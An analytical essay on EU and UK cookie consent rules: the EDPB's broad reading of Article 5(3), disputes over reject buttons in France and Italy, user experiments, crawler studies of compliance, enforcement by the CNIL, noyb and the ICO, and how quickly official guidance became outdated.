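Cookies that count visitors were the most awkward case for ordinary websites. The Working Party thought that they posed little risk if a site used them only for its own totals, informed visitors and let them opt out. But visitors can use the whole site without being counted, so the cookies did not qualify for an exemption. The authorities applied the law as it stood and suggested that legislators add a third exemption.

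The test is technically sound because it depends on a cookie's purpose. Two cookies can hold the same kind of number and expire on the same day, while one keeps a customer logged in and the other builds an advertising profile. If a single cookie does both, the website needs consent for the advertising use.

An inspector can count a website's cookies in seconds but has to rely on the site's own account of what they are for. In the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the Cookie Banner Taskforce* (2023), a group of national authorities reported that the available tools could list cookies but not show their purposes, so an authority had to ask the website's owner for documentation. The group also concluded that nobody could keep a stable, reliable list of essential cookies, because the features of cookies change regularly.

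### Which techniques the rule covers

The consultation draft of the EDPB's *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023) covered techniques other than ordinary cookies. EDPB chair Anu Talus said the aim was to stop companies using newer techniques to get around the consent obligation. The Board adopted the final text in October 2024. The Swedish edition is *Riktlinjer 2/2023 om det tekniska tillämpningsområdet för artikel 5.3 i direktivet* (2024).

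The EDPB reads each element of the rule broadly. The rule covers information no matter who put it on the device. "Storage" has no minimum size or duration, so a copy that the browser holds briefly in memory counts. A company "gains access" if it takes steps to obtain information from the device, usually by instructing the device to send it, even if the information goes to a different company. The rule does not cover information that an app uses only inside the device.

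On this reading, a tracking link involves both storage and access. The browser stores the link, at least temporarily, when it loads the page or message containing it. The link then acts as an instruction to send back the identifier it contains. The EDPB applies similar reasoning to tracking pixels and to scripts that hash the email addresses people type into a form so that several companies can recognise the same customer.

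The final text is broader than the draft in at least one respect. In the draft, the EDPB accepted that a device that communicates only with its owner's phone, for example over Bluetooth, could fall outside the rule until the phone passed the data on. In the final version, a device that connects to a public network, even indirectly, is itself protected equipment.

### The objection that the reading goes too far

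Lawyers complained from the start that this reading was too broad. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) warned of unintended consequences, and an article in the National Law Review called it unexpected that a browser's temporary copy could trigger the rule on its own. LexisNexis' *EDPB’s final EU ePrivacy Article 5(3) ‘cookie rule’ Guidelines* (2024) found only limited differences between the consultation draft and the final version, and still called the Board's approach extremely expansive.

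Critics also argued that a tracking link reads nothing from the device, because the identifier is part of the address, which a browser sends whenever someone follows a link. The EDPB answers that the identifier was on the device before the click, and that somebody put it there in order to get it back.

The EDPB is right that browsers store copies of pages and send identifiers back, but they do the same with harmless content, so its definition cannot separate tracking from ordinary browsing. A browser requests every photograph in a news article from a server and usually keeps it on the reader's device for a while. Someone who types a question into a contact form also stores text on the device, which the site's code then sends to the company.

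That line therefore depends on the exemptions, which the EDPB expressly left out of the guidelines. It notes only that being covered by the rule does not always mean needing consent, and that each case needs its own assessment. That is enough for the photograph and the contact form, which the user asked for. It is less helpful for the shop that pays commission to its partners, which the EDPB gives as an example of a tracking link that the rule covers, without saying whether the shop needs consent. The 2012 opinion suggests that it might, because the Working Party listed tracking commissions for third-party adverts as a purpose that requires consent.

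The treatment of IP addresses is the weakest part technically. The EDPB says the rule can apply if a company tracks people by IP address alone and the address originates from the user's equipment, as with the fixed address of a home router. An address that an internet provider shares among many customers may not count. A website usually cannot tell which kind it has received, yet the EDPB requires it to comply unless it can ensure that the address does not come from a user's equipment. In practice, websites that track people this way must nearly always comply. The EDPB does distinguish tracking from the ordinary use of an address to deliver a page, so a website need not ask permission before replying to a visitor.

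The objection is much weaker for pixels. The preamble to the 2002 directive lists "web bugs", an older name for tracking pixels, among the devices that can seriously intrude on privacy, so the legislators evidently meant to cover them. The guidelines therefore describe the technology correctly, and their most contentious extension of the rule is to plain links and IP addresses. Those are also the cases where website owners most need an answer on consent, which the EDPB does not give.

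### Whether refusing must be as easy as accepting

Another dispute concerned banner design. Many websites offered an "accept all" button and a "settings" button, so visitors could refuse only on a second screen. Between May 2021 and August 2022, the campaign group noyb sent several hundred complaints about banners to 18 authorities, according to the CNIL's *EDPB adopts final report of outcome of the cookie banner task force* (2023). The authorities formed a taskforce, coordinated by the CNIL and the Austrian authority, that met 13 times.

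The authorities needed a special group because the GDPR's procedure for cross-border cases does not apply to the placing of cookies, so no joint procedure forces them to agree. The taskforce therefore described its conclusions as a common denominator and a minimum threshold, and warned that meeting them would not guarantee approval by a national authority.

The authorities did not agree on the main question, which was whether every banner screen with a consent button must also have an option to refuse. A "vast majority" considered it an infringement to leave that option out. A few replied that they could not find an infringement, because Article 5(3) does not explicitly mention a reject option.

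The minority had a point about the text, and its view also fits the default, under which ignoring the banner amounts to refusing. But a banner that covers half a phone screen is hard to ignore, and for many people the only quick way to remove it is to accept. The law is also more explicit about refusal than the minority suggested. The preamble to the 2009 amendment, which the Working Party quoted in 2012, refers to an obligation to "offer the right to refuse", though it does not specify on which screen.

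The authorities agreed that a banner does not produce valid consent if its only alternative to accepting is a link, such as "continue without accepting", placed in a paragraph with nothing to draw attention to it. But they decided that they could not impose a general standard for colour and contrast. They gave one example of a clearly misleading button, a refusal option whose text almost nobody could read against its background.

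### France and Italy

The French authority, the CNIL, has the clearest position. It regards a banner as unlawful if it has no option to refuse at the same level as the option to accept. The CNIL says it had already taken this view in its guidelines and in several sanctions before the taskforce reported.

Researchers have presented Italy as the opposite case. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, cite the Italian authority as specifically discouraging an equal path for accepting and refusing. They quote its statement that the action a visitor takes on first opening a website "may never consist in refusing such consent". (Toubiana works at the CNIL.)

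Taken as a whole, the Italian guidelines of June 2021 are much closer to the French position than that sentence suggests. The Garante's default is that a site sets no tracking cookies. A visitor who wants to keep that default should be able to close the banner by clicking an X, usually in the top right corner, without opening another page. The X must be as visible as the other buttons, and continuing without consent must be as easy as giving it. The quoted sentence is best read as meaning that a website may ask people to switch tracking on, but may not start tracking and then ask them to switch it off.

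Both authorities therefore let visitors refuse with one click on the first screen, through a clearly labelled option in France and an X in Italy. People who click an X may think that they are only dismissing a message, not refusing cookies. A company that uses one banner for both countries may also have to provide both ways to refuse.

The Garante and the EDPB also differed slightly on scrolling. The Garante agreed that scrolling alone is not consent, but said it might be part of a process in which the visitor makes an unambiguous choice that the website can record.

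Data protection authorities also disagree about accept-or-pay banners, as Rasaii, Gosain and Gasser note in *Thou Shalt Not Reject* (2023). These banners require visitors either to accept tracking or to buy a subscription. The Garante considers it unlawful for a site to shut out people who refuse tracking unless it offers them equivalent content without tracking, and it decides case by case whether the alternative is good enough. Rasaii and colleagues found accept-or-pay banners on 280 of 45,222 websites, but on more than 8.5% of the thousand most popular sites in Germany. In a test of sites that shared one subscription service, subscribers received no tracking cookies, while other visitors received 16 on average.

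### What happens when researchers change the banner

Three experiments tested how much details of banner design matter, such as whether the reject option is on the first or second screen. These choices would hardly matter if people had firm views about cookies and acted on them.

In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues worked with a German online shop to test versions of its cookie banner on more than 80,000 real visitors. One experiment varied the banner's position, and people were more likely to respond to it at the bottom of the screen, especially on the left. Another varied the number of choices and whether the design steered people towards accepting, for instance with pre-ticked boxes. More visitors accepted tracking when given a simple yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately, and the steering had a large effect. The third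 varied the wording and the link to the privacy policy.

The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively consent to third-party cookies if a banner separated the purposes and ticked nothing in advance, the design closest to what the GDPR requires. Many visitors ignored the banner, so this does not show that 99.9% of people object to them. But a website that counts silence as refusal, as the law requires, would get almost no consent. The large number of visitors and the realistic setting make this strong evidence about that shop, though visitors to a newspaper or a social network might behave differently.

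Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, tested the effect of having a reject button on the first screen, a detail on which the authorities disagreed. They showed 40 participants the eight most common banner designs. Removing the reject button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while adding more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Consent did not depend on whether the notice blocked the page or appeared as a banner.

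Because the experiment had only 40 participants, the true effect could be noticeably larger or smaller than 22 points. Even an 11-point effect would be substantial for a website with a million visitors. The measured effect may also not carry over to the Italian solution, because an X in the corner is a different design from a labelled button.

Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, compared six banner designs in an online experiment with 3,947 people in France. Highlighting the option to decline substantially changed people's decisions, although earlier studies had found little effect from such designs. Two new designs based on behavioural research had the strongest effect. When participants then saw neutral banners, the earlier design still influenced their choices. If that holds on the real web, a person's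 answer to a fair banner depends partly on the unfair ones they saw before it. However, the follow-up was short, and people may take less care in an online study than when their own data is at stake.

These results support the majority on the reject option. They also make the taskforce's caution about colour look too lenient. Highlighting one button can change decisions well before the text on the other becomes unreadable, so the taskforce's one example covers only the most extreme cases. Its case-by-case approach is still defensible, because a highlighted reject button steers people too, and the experiments measure how far a design shifts choices without identifying which design reveals what people really want.

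### Whether the authorities used the experiments

The first two experiments were available when the Italian guidelines and the EDPB taskforce's report appeared. Utz and colleagues had called on regulators to set clear requirements for how websites obtain consent, but the taskforce's report cites no user research. Its arguments come from the wording of the law, a court judgment and the authorities' earlier opinions, and its purpose was to handle noyb's complaints consistently. The Garante's stated reasons for its new guidelines were the time that had passed, changes in the law, new technology, and its own monitoring, including the many complaints and reports it had received. It also consulted the public, including academics, before adopting them.

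The French authority came closest to using experiments as a basis for regulation. Bielova and colleagues designed their study to meet its needs, and Toubiana was one of the researchers. But the results came out in 2024, four years after the CNIL had issued its guidelines and recommendation, so they could only support the existing rules or inform a later revision.

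## Whether websites followed the cookie guidance

Researchers use automated browsers, called crawlers, to check the cookie banners of thousands of sites in dozens of languages. Their studies consistently show that far more banners let visitors refuse cookies than in 2018, but that most still lack a reject option on the first screen and many sites set tracking cookies after a visitor has refused them. Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement is due to guidance.

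### How a crawler tests a website

Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, built a crawler and ran it on 97,090 sites popular in Europe. It works in four steps:

1. The crawler looks for a part of the page that lies on top of the rest, or that ad blockers already list as a banner. It checks for a full sentence about cookies, so a footer link reading "cookie policy" does not count.
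2. A language model sorts the buttons into "accept", "reject", "close", "save" and "settings". The crawler also opens the settings, because the reject option may be there.
3. The crawler starts again with an empty browser for each possible choice, including no choice at all. Each time it opens several pages of the site and records the cookies.
4. Another model estimates from features such as a cookie's name and expiry date whether it serves analytics or advertising. A site counts as tracking only if it sets at least two such cookies.

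The team then checked 500 sites by hand. Of the 54 sites the crawler had flagged for ignoring a refusal, 49 were correct, but it caught only 49 of the 78 sites that did so. The team had deliberately accepted missed violations to avoid false accusations.

### What a crawler misses

Cookie banners are hard for software to read. The crawler in *Exploring the Cookieverse* (Rasaii, Singh and colleagues, 2023) found 513 of the 518 banners on the thousand most popular sites, but refused cookies with only 87% accuracy. It clicked the wrong button on 13 banners with labels such as "NOT Accept", because it matched words without interpreting them. Some sites also detect automated browsers and treat them differently from people, as Rasaii and colleagues warned in their work on accept-or-pay banners.

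Most crawlers start each visit with an empty browser, whereas people carry cookies from site to site. In *Intractable Cookie Crumbs*, Rasaii, Dao and colleagues (2025) had a crawler accept every banner it could on the first half of a list of 20,000 sites, then visit the second half with those cookies still in the browser. On about half of the sites in the second group, the browser sent at least one stored tracking cookie to a tracking company before the crawler clicked anything. Clicking "reject" made no immediate difference, and after a reload the browser still sent about three-quarters of these cookies. A company can therefore follow people onto sites where they refuse tracking, and a crawler that starts with an empty browser would not detect it.

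Cookie counts also leave out other tracking methods, so they cannot show whether advertisers have switched to those methods. The article *Ban Cookie Banners* argues that they have, and that banners "regulate the wrong thing" because advertisers now use device fingerprinting and profiling across sites.

The choice of test can also favour one authority's reading of the law. Italy's Garante lets visitors refuse cookies by closing the banner with an X. *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) counted labels such as "close" and "dismiss" as ways of accepting, so an Italian site that followed the Garante's guidelines could fail its test. But that assumption was often realistic. Bouhoula and colleagues found that 77.5% of the 4,974 sites with a close button set analytics or advertising cookies after the crawler clicked it.

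### Six years of archived banners

Live crawls from different years are hard to compare because researchers changed the list of sites and the software each time. Dimova and colleagues avoided this problem by replaying old copies of websites. They took monthly snapshots from the HTTP Archive, a public record of how web pages load, and filled gaps from the Wayback Machine, which stores old pages. An offline browser loaded each site as it had been at 25 points between September 2018 and September 2024. The sample was 11,364 sites in the 30 countries of the European Economic Area, with up to 500 per country.

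Of the 2,479 sites where the software detected a banner throughout the period, 73 (2.94%) had both an accept and a reject option in September 2018, and 760 (30.66%) had both in September 2024. The share rose fastest in 2022 and again from December 2023.

The direction of this trend is much more certain than the exact figures. The replay method captured only 53.2% of the banners the team found when it checked 500 sites by hand. Some banners load through long chains of scripts that the archive did not save, and the archive's browsers visited from the United States, where some sites show no banner. The comparison covers only sites that had a banner throughout, which keeps it fair over time but leaves out sites that added one later.

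A crawl of live sites by Nouwens and colleagues also suggests that Dimova and colleagues' figure of 30.66% is too low. The crawl, in August and September 2024, found a reject option on the first screen of 45% of banners. Dimova and colleagues accepted a reject option on any screen, so their figure should be the higher of the two. The gap probably reflects lost banners and buttons as well as different samples.

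### Comparing countries

To find out whether the authorities had contributed to the rise, Dimova and colleagues compared 23 countries. They took the number of cookie cases from GDPRhub, a public wiki of decisions run by the campaign group noyb, and the existence of national guidance from a noyb report. These are nine of the countries:

| Country | Banners with a reject option, September 2024 | Cookie cases | National guidance |
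|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 61% | 15 | 2020 |
| Austria | 44% | 19 | 2023 |
| Spain | 43% | 74 | 2019, 2020, 2023 |
| Slovakia | 43% | None | None |
| France | 42% | 43 | 2020 |
| Netherlands | 26% | 14 | 2019 |
| Greece | 21% | 4 | 2020 |
| Slovenia | 18% | None | None |
| Bulgaria | 14% | None | None |

Compliance correlated more strongly with published guidance (r = 0.62) than with the number of cases (r = 0.42), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Average compliance was about 38% in the 13 countries with guidance and about 24% in the other ten.

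This does not show that guidance mattered more than enforcement. With 23 countries, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.3 to 0.8 for guidance and 0 to 0.7 for cases, so they mostly overlap. Their effects are also hard to separate because the countries with guidance account for 262 of the 287 cases. An authority with enough staff to write guidance can usually investigate too, and it may work in a country where people already care more about privacy.

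The coding of guidance is also crude. Each country gets a yes or a no, so a 2019 text counts the same as a 2023 one, and a firm demand for a reject option counts the same as vague advice. The case count has the same weakness, because a warning to a small shop counts as much as a fine on Google.

Slovakia's rise is difficult to explain by guidance or enforcement, since the study lists neither there. Dimova and colleagues suggest that enforcement elsewhere spilled over. Banner suppliers may also have played a part. The most common banner platform in Slovakia is the Czech platform Shoptet, and Nouwens and colleagues found that 27% of its banners met their minimum conditions, compared with 15% of all banners. But influence from neighbouring countries cannot be the whole explanation, because Slovenia also had no guidance or cases and reached only 18%.

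### France before and after the fines

France allows a better comparison because guidance and enforcement came at different times. The CNIL published its recommendation in autumn 2020 and gave companies until the end of March 2021 to comply. On 31 December 2021 it fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because visitors to their sites could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them.

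Dimova and colleagues saw no comparable rise in reject options after the recommendation or after the deadline. After the fines, 16% more French sites had a reject option by March 2022, and a further 22% by September. In April, Google announced that it would redesign its banner. It did so across the EU, and Facebook's owner, Meta, made similar changes outside France.

This is the best evidence that enforcement got websites to change when guidance alone had not. But it covers only one country, and the French sample contains only 81 sites with a banner throughout, so a single site changes the rate by more than a percentage point. Reject options also became more common across Europe in 2022, which may explain some of the French rise. Toubiana, one of the researchers, works at the CNIL, and the conclusion about the fines makes the regulator look effective. However, the study also concluded that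 the CNIL's recommendation alone had not changed websites, and others can repeat the count because the archives are public.

The fines also depended on the guidance. They were for the fault that the CNIL had described in 2020, and Google redesigned its banner according to the CNIL's guidelines. Without such guidance, a fined company would have to guess what the authority wanted. Most likely, the guidance specified the change and the fines gave companies a reason to make it.

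The second surge, from December 2023, has no such obvious cause. Dimova and colleagues mention the EDPB's November 2023 draft on the scope of the cookie rule as one possibility. That seems unlikely, because the draft did not discuss buttons.

### Complaints by noyb

Campaigners have also got websites to change their banners without any fine. In May 2021 noyb wrote to more than 500 sites that used banners from OneTrust, a large supplier, and told each one what was wrong before complaining to the authorities. By August it reported that sites had fixed 42% of the problems. Dimova and colleagues found that the share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022, a period that included a second round of complaints.

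Some of these sites would have improved anyway in 2022. That is a weaker explanation for the early response, which came months before the French fines. Unlike general guidance, each letter described faults on the company's own site and threatened a complaint if the company did nothing.

### The role of banner suppliers

Many websites buy ready-made cookie banners from companies called consent management platforms. A platform could, in principle, correct thousands of sites by changing its default settings. Two large studies seem to contradict each other about whether platforms have made a difference.

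Nouwens and colleagues examined 254,148 sites in 31 countries and found banners on 67% of them. Platforms supplied at least two-thirds of the banners. Only 15% of banners met the team's three minimum conditions: accept and reject options of similar prominence on the first screen, no optional purposes ticked in advance, and a way to consent to purposes separately. The rate was 65% for banners from Shopify, a platform for online shops, and 4% for those from Osano.

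The choice of platform explained 17.8% of the variation in compliance between sites, and the existence of national guidance explained 0.8%. Guidance was associated with a rise in compliance of 2.8 percentage points, and past fines had no detectable effect. The researchers warned that no complete list of fines exists and that the result does not prove fines are ineffective.

The gap between 17.8% and 0.8% is a poor measure of what guidance achieved. Guidance is the same for every site in a country, so it cannot explain differences between sites within that country, whereas the platform variable has more than a hundred categories. The reported statistics also imply that the calculation covered all 270,369 sites on the target list, including those without a banner. Those sites have no platform and cannot pass, so including them would exaggerate the benefit of having a platform. The law can also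 influence the choice of platform, because a company worried about an authority may pick a stricter supplier.

Dimova and colleagues also found large differences between platforms. In 2024 a reject option appeared on 55% of Cookiebot's banners, 49% of OneTrust's and 13% of those made with Cookies Consent, a free tool. It appeared on 27% of banners that sites had built themselves. But the share of banners with a reject option rose in much the same way on sites with and without a platform, and no major platform ever moved all its customers to a compliant design. Customers can change the default settings, and the researchers conclude that website owners made most of the improvements.

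The two studies are compatible, because one explains differences between sites at a single date and the other explains change over six years. Platforms could have done more, but they compete for customers who want high consent rates, and some offer tools that test which design gets the most people to accept.

Websites have complied better on pre-ticked boxes, which the Court of Justice rejected as a form of consent in 2019. Nouwens and colleagues note that studies from 2020 found these boxes on roughly half of banners with separate choices, compared with 17% in their own crawl. The samples differ, so the true fall may be smaller or larger.

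### Sites that ignore a refusal

Rejecting cookies often did not stop sites from setting them. Bouhoula and colleagues clicked "reject" on 16,231 sites, and 65.4% still set analytics or advertising cookies. Among all sites with a banner, 73.4% set such cookies before the visitor made a choice.

More popular sites were more likely to offer a reject option but also more likely to ignore a refusal. Among the top thousand sites in each country, 55% of banners with an accept button had no reject option, compared with 64% on much less popular sites. But 70% of the top thousand ignored a refusal, compared with about 57% of the less popular sites. Companies may have fixed the visible part of their banners because complainants and authorities look at it first.

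The 65.4% probably includes some lawful tracking. The crawler put analytics and advertising cookies into one category, and some countries exempt certain cookies that only measure how well a site works. The model that classifies cookies can also make mistakes, although the hand check found few false alarms. Even if a third of the reported violations were lawful, more than four in ten sites would still have ignored refusals.

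The CNIL's 2025 fines show the same shift from missing reject buttons to ones that do not work. In September it fined the clothing retailer Shein €150 million. Shein's site had set advertising cookies as soon as visitors arrived and kept setting them after people clicked to refuse all. On the same day the CNIL fined Google €325 million, partly for setting cookies without valid consent when people created an account and partly for showing adverts among the emails in Gmail. Google had already been fined for cookie violations in 2020 and 2021. Those fines led it to add a reject option but did not prevent a new violation in another part of its service.

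A smaller case suggests that improvements may not last. In 2019 noyb complained about the French website of Vanity Fair. The CNIL ordered the publisher, Condé Nast, to comply in 2021 and closed the file in 2022. Later checks found that the site was setting cookies without consent again, and in November 2025 the CNIL fined the company €750,000.

### The UK's review of 1,000 websites

The largest recent test of enforcement was in the UK, which kept the EU's cookie rules after Brexit. In January 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) announced that it would bring the country's 1,000 most popular sites into compliance. It had already assessed the top 200 and raised concerns with 134 of them (ICO, 2025).

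It tested whether a site set advertising cookies before the visitor chose, whether refusing was as easy as accepting, and whether the site set such cookies without consent. In December the ICO (2025) reported the results:

| Result | Sites |
|---|---|
| Passed without any intervention | 415 |
| Failed, then passed after letters or an investigation | 564 |
| Still failing | 21 |

Of the 585 sites that failed at first, 96% passed after the regulator contacted them. The regulator sent preliminary enforcement notices in only 17 cases. It also approached the platforms that supply banners to nearly 80% of the top 500 sites, and the platforms changed their products so that their banner options comply by default.

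UK guidance on cookies already existed, so the first round of tests shows roughly what guidance and occasional fines had achieved among large sites after several years. In its letters, the regulator told companies that it had tested their sites and would test them again. The review is therefore strong evidence for individual enforcement, although it had no comparison group and some sites might have improved during 2025 without a letter.

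Outsiders cannot verify the result. The ICO (2025) refused a request for the list of sites and the method of choosing them, arguing that disclosure would harm its continuing work. It withheld the list again in March 2026, three months after announcing its success, according to the entry for *IC-479478-B9S0* (ICO, 2026).

The closest independent check found much lower compliance, but on different sites. For *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026) ran a crawler from the UK in May 2026 on 3,000 sites drawn from a global ranking. Two-thirds of the sites were outside the top thousand, so the regulator had probably never contacted most of them. Of the 1,058 banners they found, 33% had no direct way to refuse and another 17% made refusing less prominent than accepting. Tracking activity rose about five-fold on average after the crawler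 accepted a banner, so a missing reject option can matter a great deal.

In the crawl, 31% of the listed sites failed to load, in some cases because the crawler tried only one form of the address. The crawl also took place under slightly different rules from the regulator's review. Since February 2026, UK law has let sites use some analytics cookies without consent if they inform visitors and let them opt out.

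Clarke and Mehrnezhad also tested the banners with a screen reader, software that reads pages aloud to blind people. Only 42% of banners had buttons with descriptive labels, so a banner can pass a visual check for equal buttons and still leave a blind visitor unsure which button refuses cookies.

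## How long the guidance stayed current

A website can follow official guidance and still break the law if the guidance is out of date. Until July 2020, the Spanish authority told website owners they could treat continued browsing after a cookie notice as consent to cookies, although the GDPR had required a clear affirmative action for consent since May 2018.

The table covers eight texts. For each one, the gap is the time from the first event that clearly contradicted part of the text or made part of it outdated to the date when the authority replaced the text.

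| Guidance | Adopted | First overtaken by | Replaced | Gap | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK cookie guidance | May 2012 | GDPR applies, 25 May 2018 | 3 July 2019 | 13 months | Law |
| UK anonymisation code | November 2012 | GDPR applies, 25 May 2018 | 28 March 2025 | 6 years 10 months | Law |
| Spanish cookie guide | April 2013 | GDPR applies, 25 May 2018 | 28 July 2020 | 2 years 2 months | Law |
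| French cookie recommendation | 5 December 2013 | GDPR applies, 25 May 2018 | 4 July 2019 | 13 months | Law |
| EU opinion on anonymisation | 10 April 2014 | Proof about k-anonymity, 2019 | Not yet; draft of 7 July 2026 | About 7 years so far | Error |
| EU opinion on device fingerprinting | 25 November 2014 | Newer tracking methods, no single date | Supplemented October 2024 | Unknown | Technology |
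| French cookie guidelines | 4 July 2019 | Conseil d'État ruling, 19 June 2020 | 17 September 2020 | 3 months | Law |
| EU draft on pseudonymisation | 16 January 2025 | EDPS v SRB, 4 September 2025 | Not yet | 15 months so far | Law |

### Law, technology and error

Guidance most often went out of date because the law changed, which happened in six of the eight cases. In four of them the GDPR took effect, and in two a court ruled against the authority.

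That count probably understates the effect of technology. A judgment has a date, but advertisers adopted new tracking methods gradually, so there is no exact date when the 2014 advice on fingerprinting stopped being enough. The eight texts also aren't a random sample, because guidance that has never needed revision attracts little comment. For example, the Working Party's 2012 opinion on exempt cookies is still in use after 14 years. It sorts cookies by purpose, and the purposes have changed much less than the techniques.

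The UK code shows that a change in the law can leave most of the advice intact. The ICO wrote the code for the Data Protection Act 1998, which no longer applies, but in *About this guidance* (2025) the ICO still treats the code's best-known method, the motivated intruder test, as an established concept.

The 2014 opinion on anonymisation is the hardest to classify because several events overtook different parts of it. El Emam and Álvarez criticised it within ten months, the GDPR replaced the directive it interpreted, and EDPS v SRB contradicted its rule on original records. It counts as an error here because its rating of k-anonymity was already wrong when it was adopted. The EDPB instead attributes the update to new case law, EU-wide data spaces, and developments in AI and other technology. An organisation that reads only the EDPB's explanation has no particular reason to recheck a k-anonymous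 table.

### Continued browsing as consent

In 2012 and 2013 the British, French and Spanish authorities accepted that visitors could agree to cookies by continuing to browse. The ICO said a site could infer consent from actions such as moving from one page to another. The CNIL let a site treat further browsing as agreement if a banner had explained this. The Working Party was only slightly stricter, and in a working document of October 2013 it counted clicking on a link or image on the entry page as active behaviour.

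The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, so the authorities had two years' notice of its stricter definition of consent. None of the three had changed its advice by the time the GDPR applied. One likely reason is that the Commission proposed a new ePrivacy Regulation in January 2017, which would have replaced the cookie rule and soon made any new guidance obsolete. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025.

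The Court of Justice then ruled on consent in Planet49 on 1 October 2019. Planet49, a German company, had run an online lottery in 2013 with two checkboxes under the entry form. The first was empty and concerned advertising from sponsors. The second was already ticked and allowed cookies that would track the player's browsing for an advertising company, though players could untick it and still take part. The Court held that leaving a box ticked is not consent, since nobody can tell whether the player read the text beside it. It held the same under both the GDPR and the 1995 directive, so guidance that had accepted inaction as consent was wrong about the law even before 2018.

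The judgment did not strictly settle whether continued browsing counts as consent, because a visitor who opens another page has taken some action. On 8 November 2019, five weeks after the judgment, the Spanish authority published a new edition of its guide that still accepted continued browsing as consent if the notice was clear enough.

The EDPB settled the authorities' position on 4 May 2020 in its Guidelines 05/2020 on consent, which updated a text that the Working Party had finalised in April 2018. The only substantive changes concerned cookie walls, which shut out visitors who refuse cookies, and scrolling, which the EDPB said could never count as consent. A site cannot easily tell whether a visitor is scrolling to agree or just to read. Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it, which is hard to arrange when people consent by scrolling.

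The Spanish authority changed its guide on 28 July 2020 and gave websites until 31 October to comply. A company that had redesigned its banner to match the November 2019 edition therefore had to redesign it again within a year.

In France the gap was longer in practice than the 13 months in the table. The CNIL withdrew its old recommendation in July 2019 but announced a transition period in which it would still accept continued browsing as consent. Two campaign groups, La Quadrature du Net and Caliopen, challenged this before the Conseil d'État and lost on 16 October 2019, two weeks after Planet49. In June 2020 the same court annulled part of the CNIL's new guidelines because the CNIL had used a non-binding text to impose a general ban on cookie walls. The CNIL issued corrected guidelines in September 2020, and the transition period ended on 31 March 2021, nearly three years after the GDPR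 took effect.

### Why the anonymisation update took so long

The EDPB publishes a work programme about every two years, and the programmes show how long the anonymisation update was pending. In February 2019 the EDPB (2019) planned to update two other Working Party opinions, on legitimate interest and on who is responsible for data, but not the one on anonymisation. According to Stalla-Bourdillon, the programme for 2021 and 2022 included a single guideline on anonymisation and pseudonymisation. In February 2023 the EDPB (2023) split it in two. The EDPB (2024) listed both guidelines again in October 2024, by which time the Commission had passed on requests for them from the Council and from stakeholders. The EDPB (2026) still listed both in February 2026.

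The Board also listed guidelines on children's data in its programmes of 2019, 2023, 2024 and 2026, but in February 2026 it still had not published a draft. Part of the delay therefore comes from the Board planning more guidelines than it finishes. Once the Board made anonymisation a priority and formed its sprint team in spring 2026, the draft was ready within a few months, although the team could build on years of earlier work.

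The authorities also had to agree with one another, and they started from different national laws. The Article 29 Working Party noted in 2014 that the test in German and Slovenian law was whether re-identification would take disproportionate effort, whereas under French law data stayed personal even if re-identification was extremely difficult and unlikely. The GDPR replaced these definitions, but differences in interpretation remained. The Board's 2026 programme still includes aligning inconsistent national guidance with the Board's own.

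The dispute behind EDPS v SRB began in 2020 and reached judgment only in September 2025. The Board had a reason to wait for the outcome, because any new guideline on anonymisation depended on it. The Board published its pseudonymisation draft eight months before the judgment, which contradicted part of that draft. The anonymisation draft came ten months after the judgment and could take it into account. It is unclear whether the Board deliberately held that draft back.

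The need for agreement cannot fully explain the delays, because the UK authority worked alone and was also slow. It had published its original code within about six months of opening the consultation, which IT Pro's *ICO issues code of practice on anonymising personal data* dates to 31 May 2012. The replacement took four years from announcement to publication. Say (2021), in *ICO to update anonymisation guidance*, reported in March 2021 that the ICO would publish the new text chapter by chapter. Of two law firms that followed the process, Taylor Wessing dates the first draft to May 2021 and Pinsent Masons mentions further drafts in 2022. The ICO published the final guidance in March 2025. Anonymisation guidance seems harder to revise than guidance on cookie banners, whether authorities work alone or together.

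The EDPB could have corrected only the k-anonymity rating soon after the proof appeared, without first deciding whose ability to identify people matters. It made a similarly narrow change in 2020, when it revised two points in the consent guidelines and left the rest almost untouched.

The 2014 opinion still has no final replacement. The consultation on the draft replacement closed on 30 October 2026, and the law firm Sidley Austin expects much of the text to stay largely intact, as it has with earlier guidelines. Finishing it may still take a while. The Board took 11 months to finish its guidelines on the scope of the cookie rule, and its October 2024 draft on legitimate interest was still unfinished 16 months later.

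### What happened in the meantime

In 2023 the CNIL still judged Doctissimo, and the Italian authority still judged Thin, by the criteria in an opinion that the Working Party had written nine years earlier for a directive no longer in force. The age of the criteria probably made no difference in Doctissimo's case, because hashing IP addresses without a key would also fail under the 2026 draft. Thin might have had a better argument under the new draft, which lets an independent recipient rely on its own inability to identify people.

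National authorities and other bodies also published their own advice. Stalla-Bourdillon lists texts from the French, Irish and Spanish authorities, the EDPS and ENISA, and a paper by the G7 countries' authorities that compares their approaches. An organisation working in several countries therefore had plenty of advice but no up-to-date text that all the EU authorities had agreed on.

The EDPB does not expect new assessments of data cleared under the 2014 opinion, so the old text will remain relevant for even longer. This is reasonable, because companies that followed official advice in good faith would otherwise have to review twelve years of releases, and nobody can recall a dataset that thousands of people have downloaded. Much of the old opinion was also stricter than the new draft, so data that met those parts of it would usually pass again.

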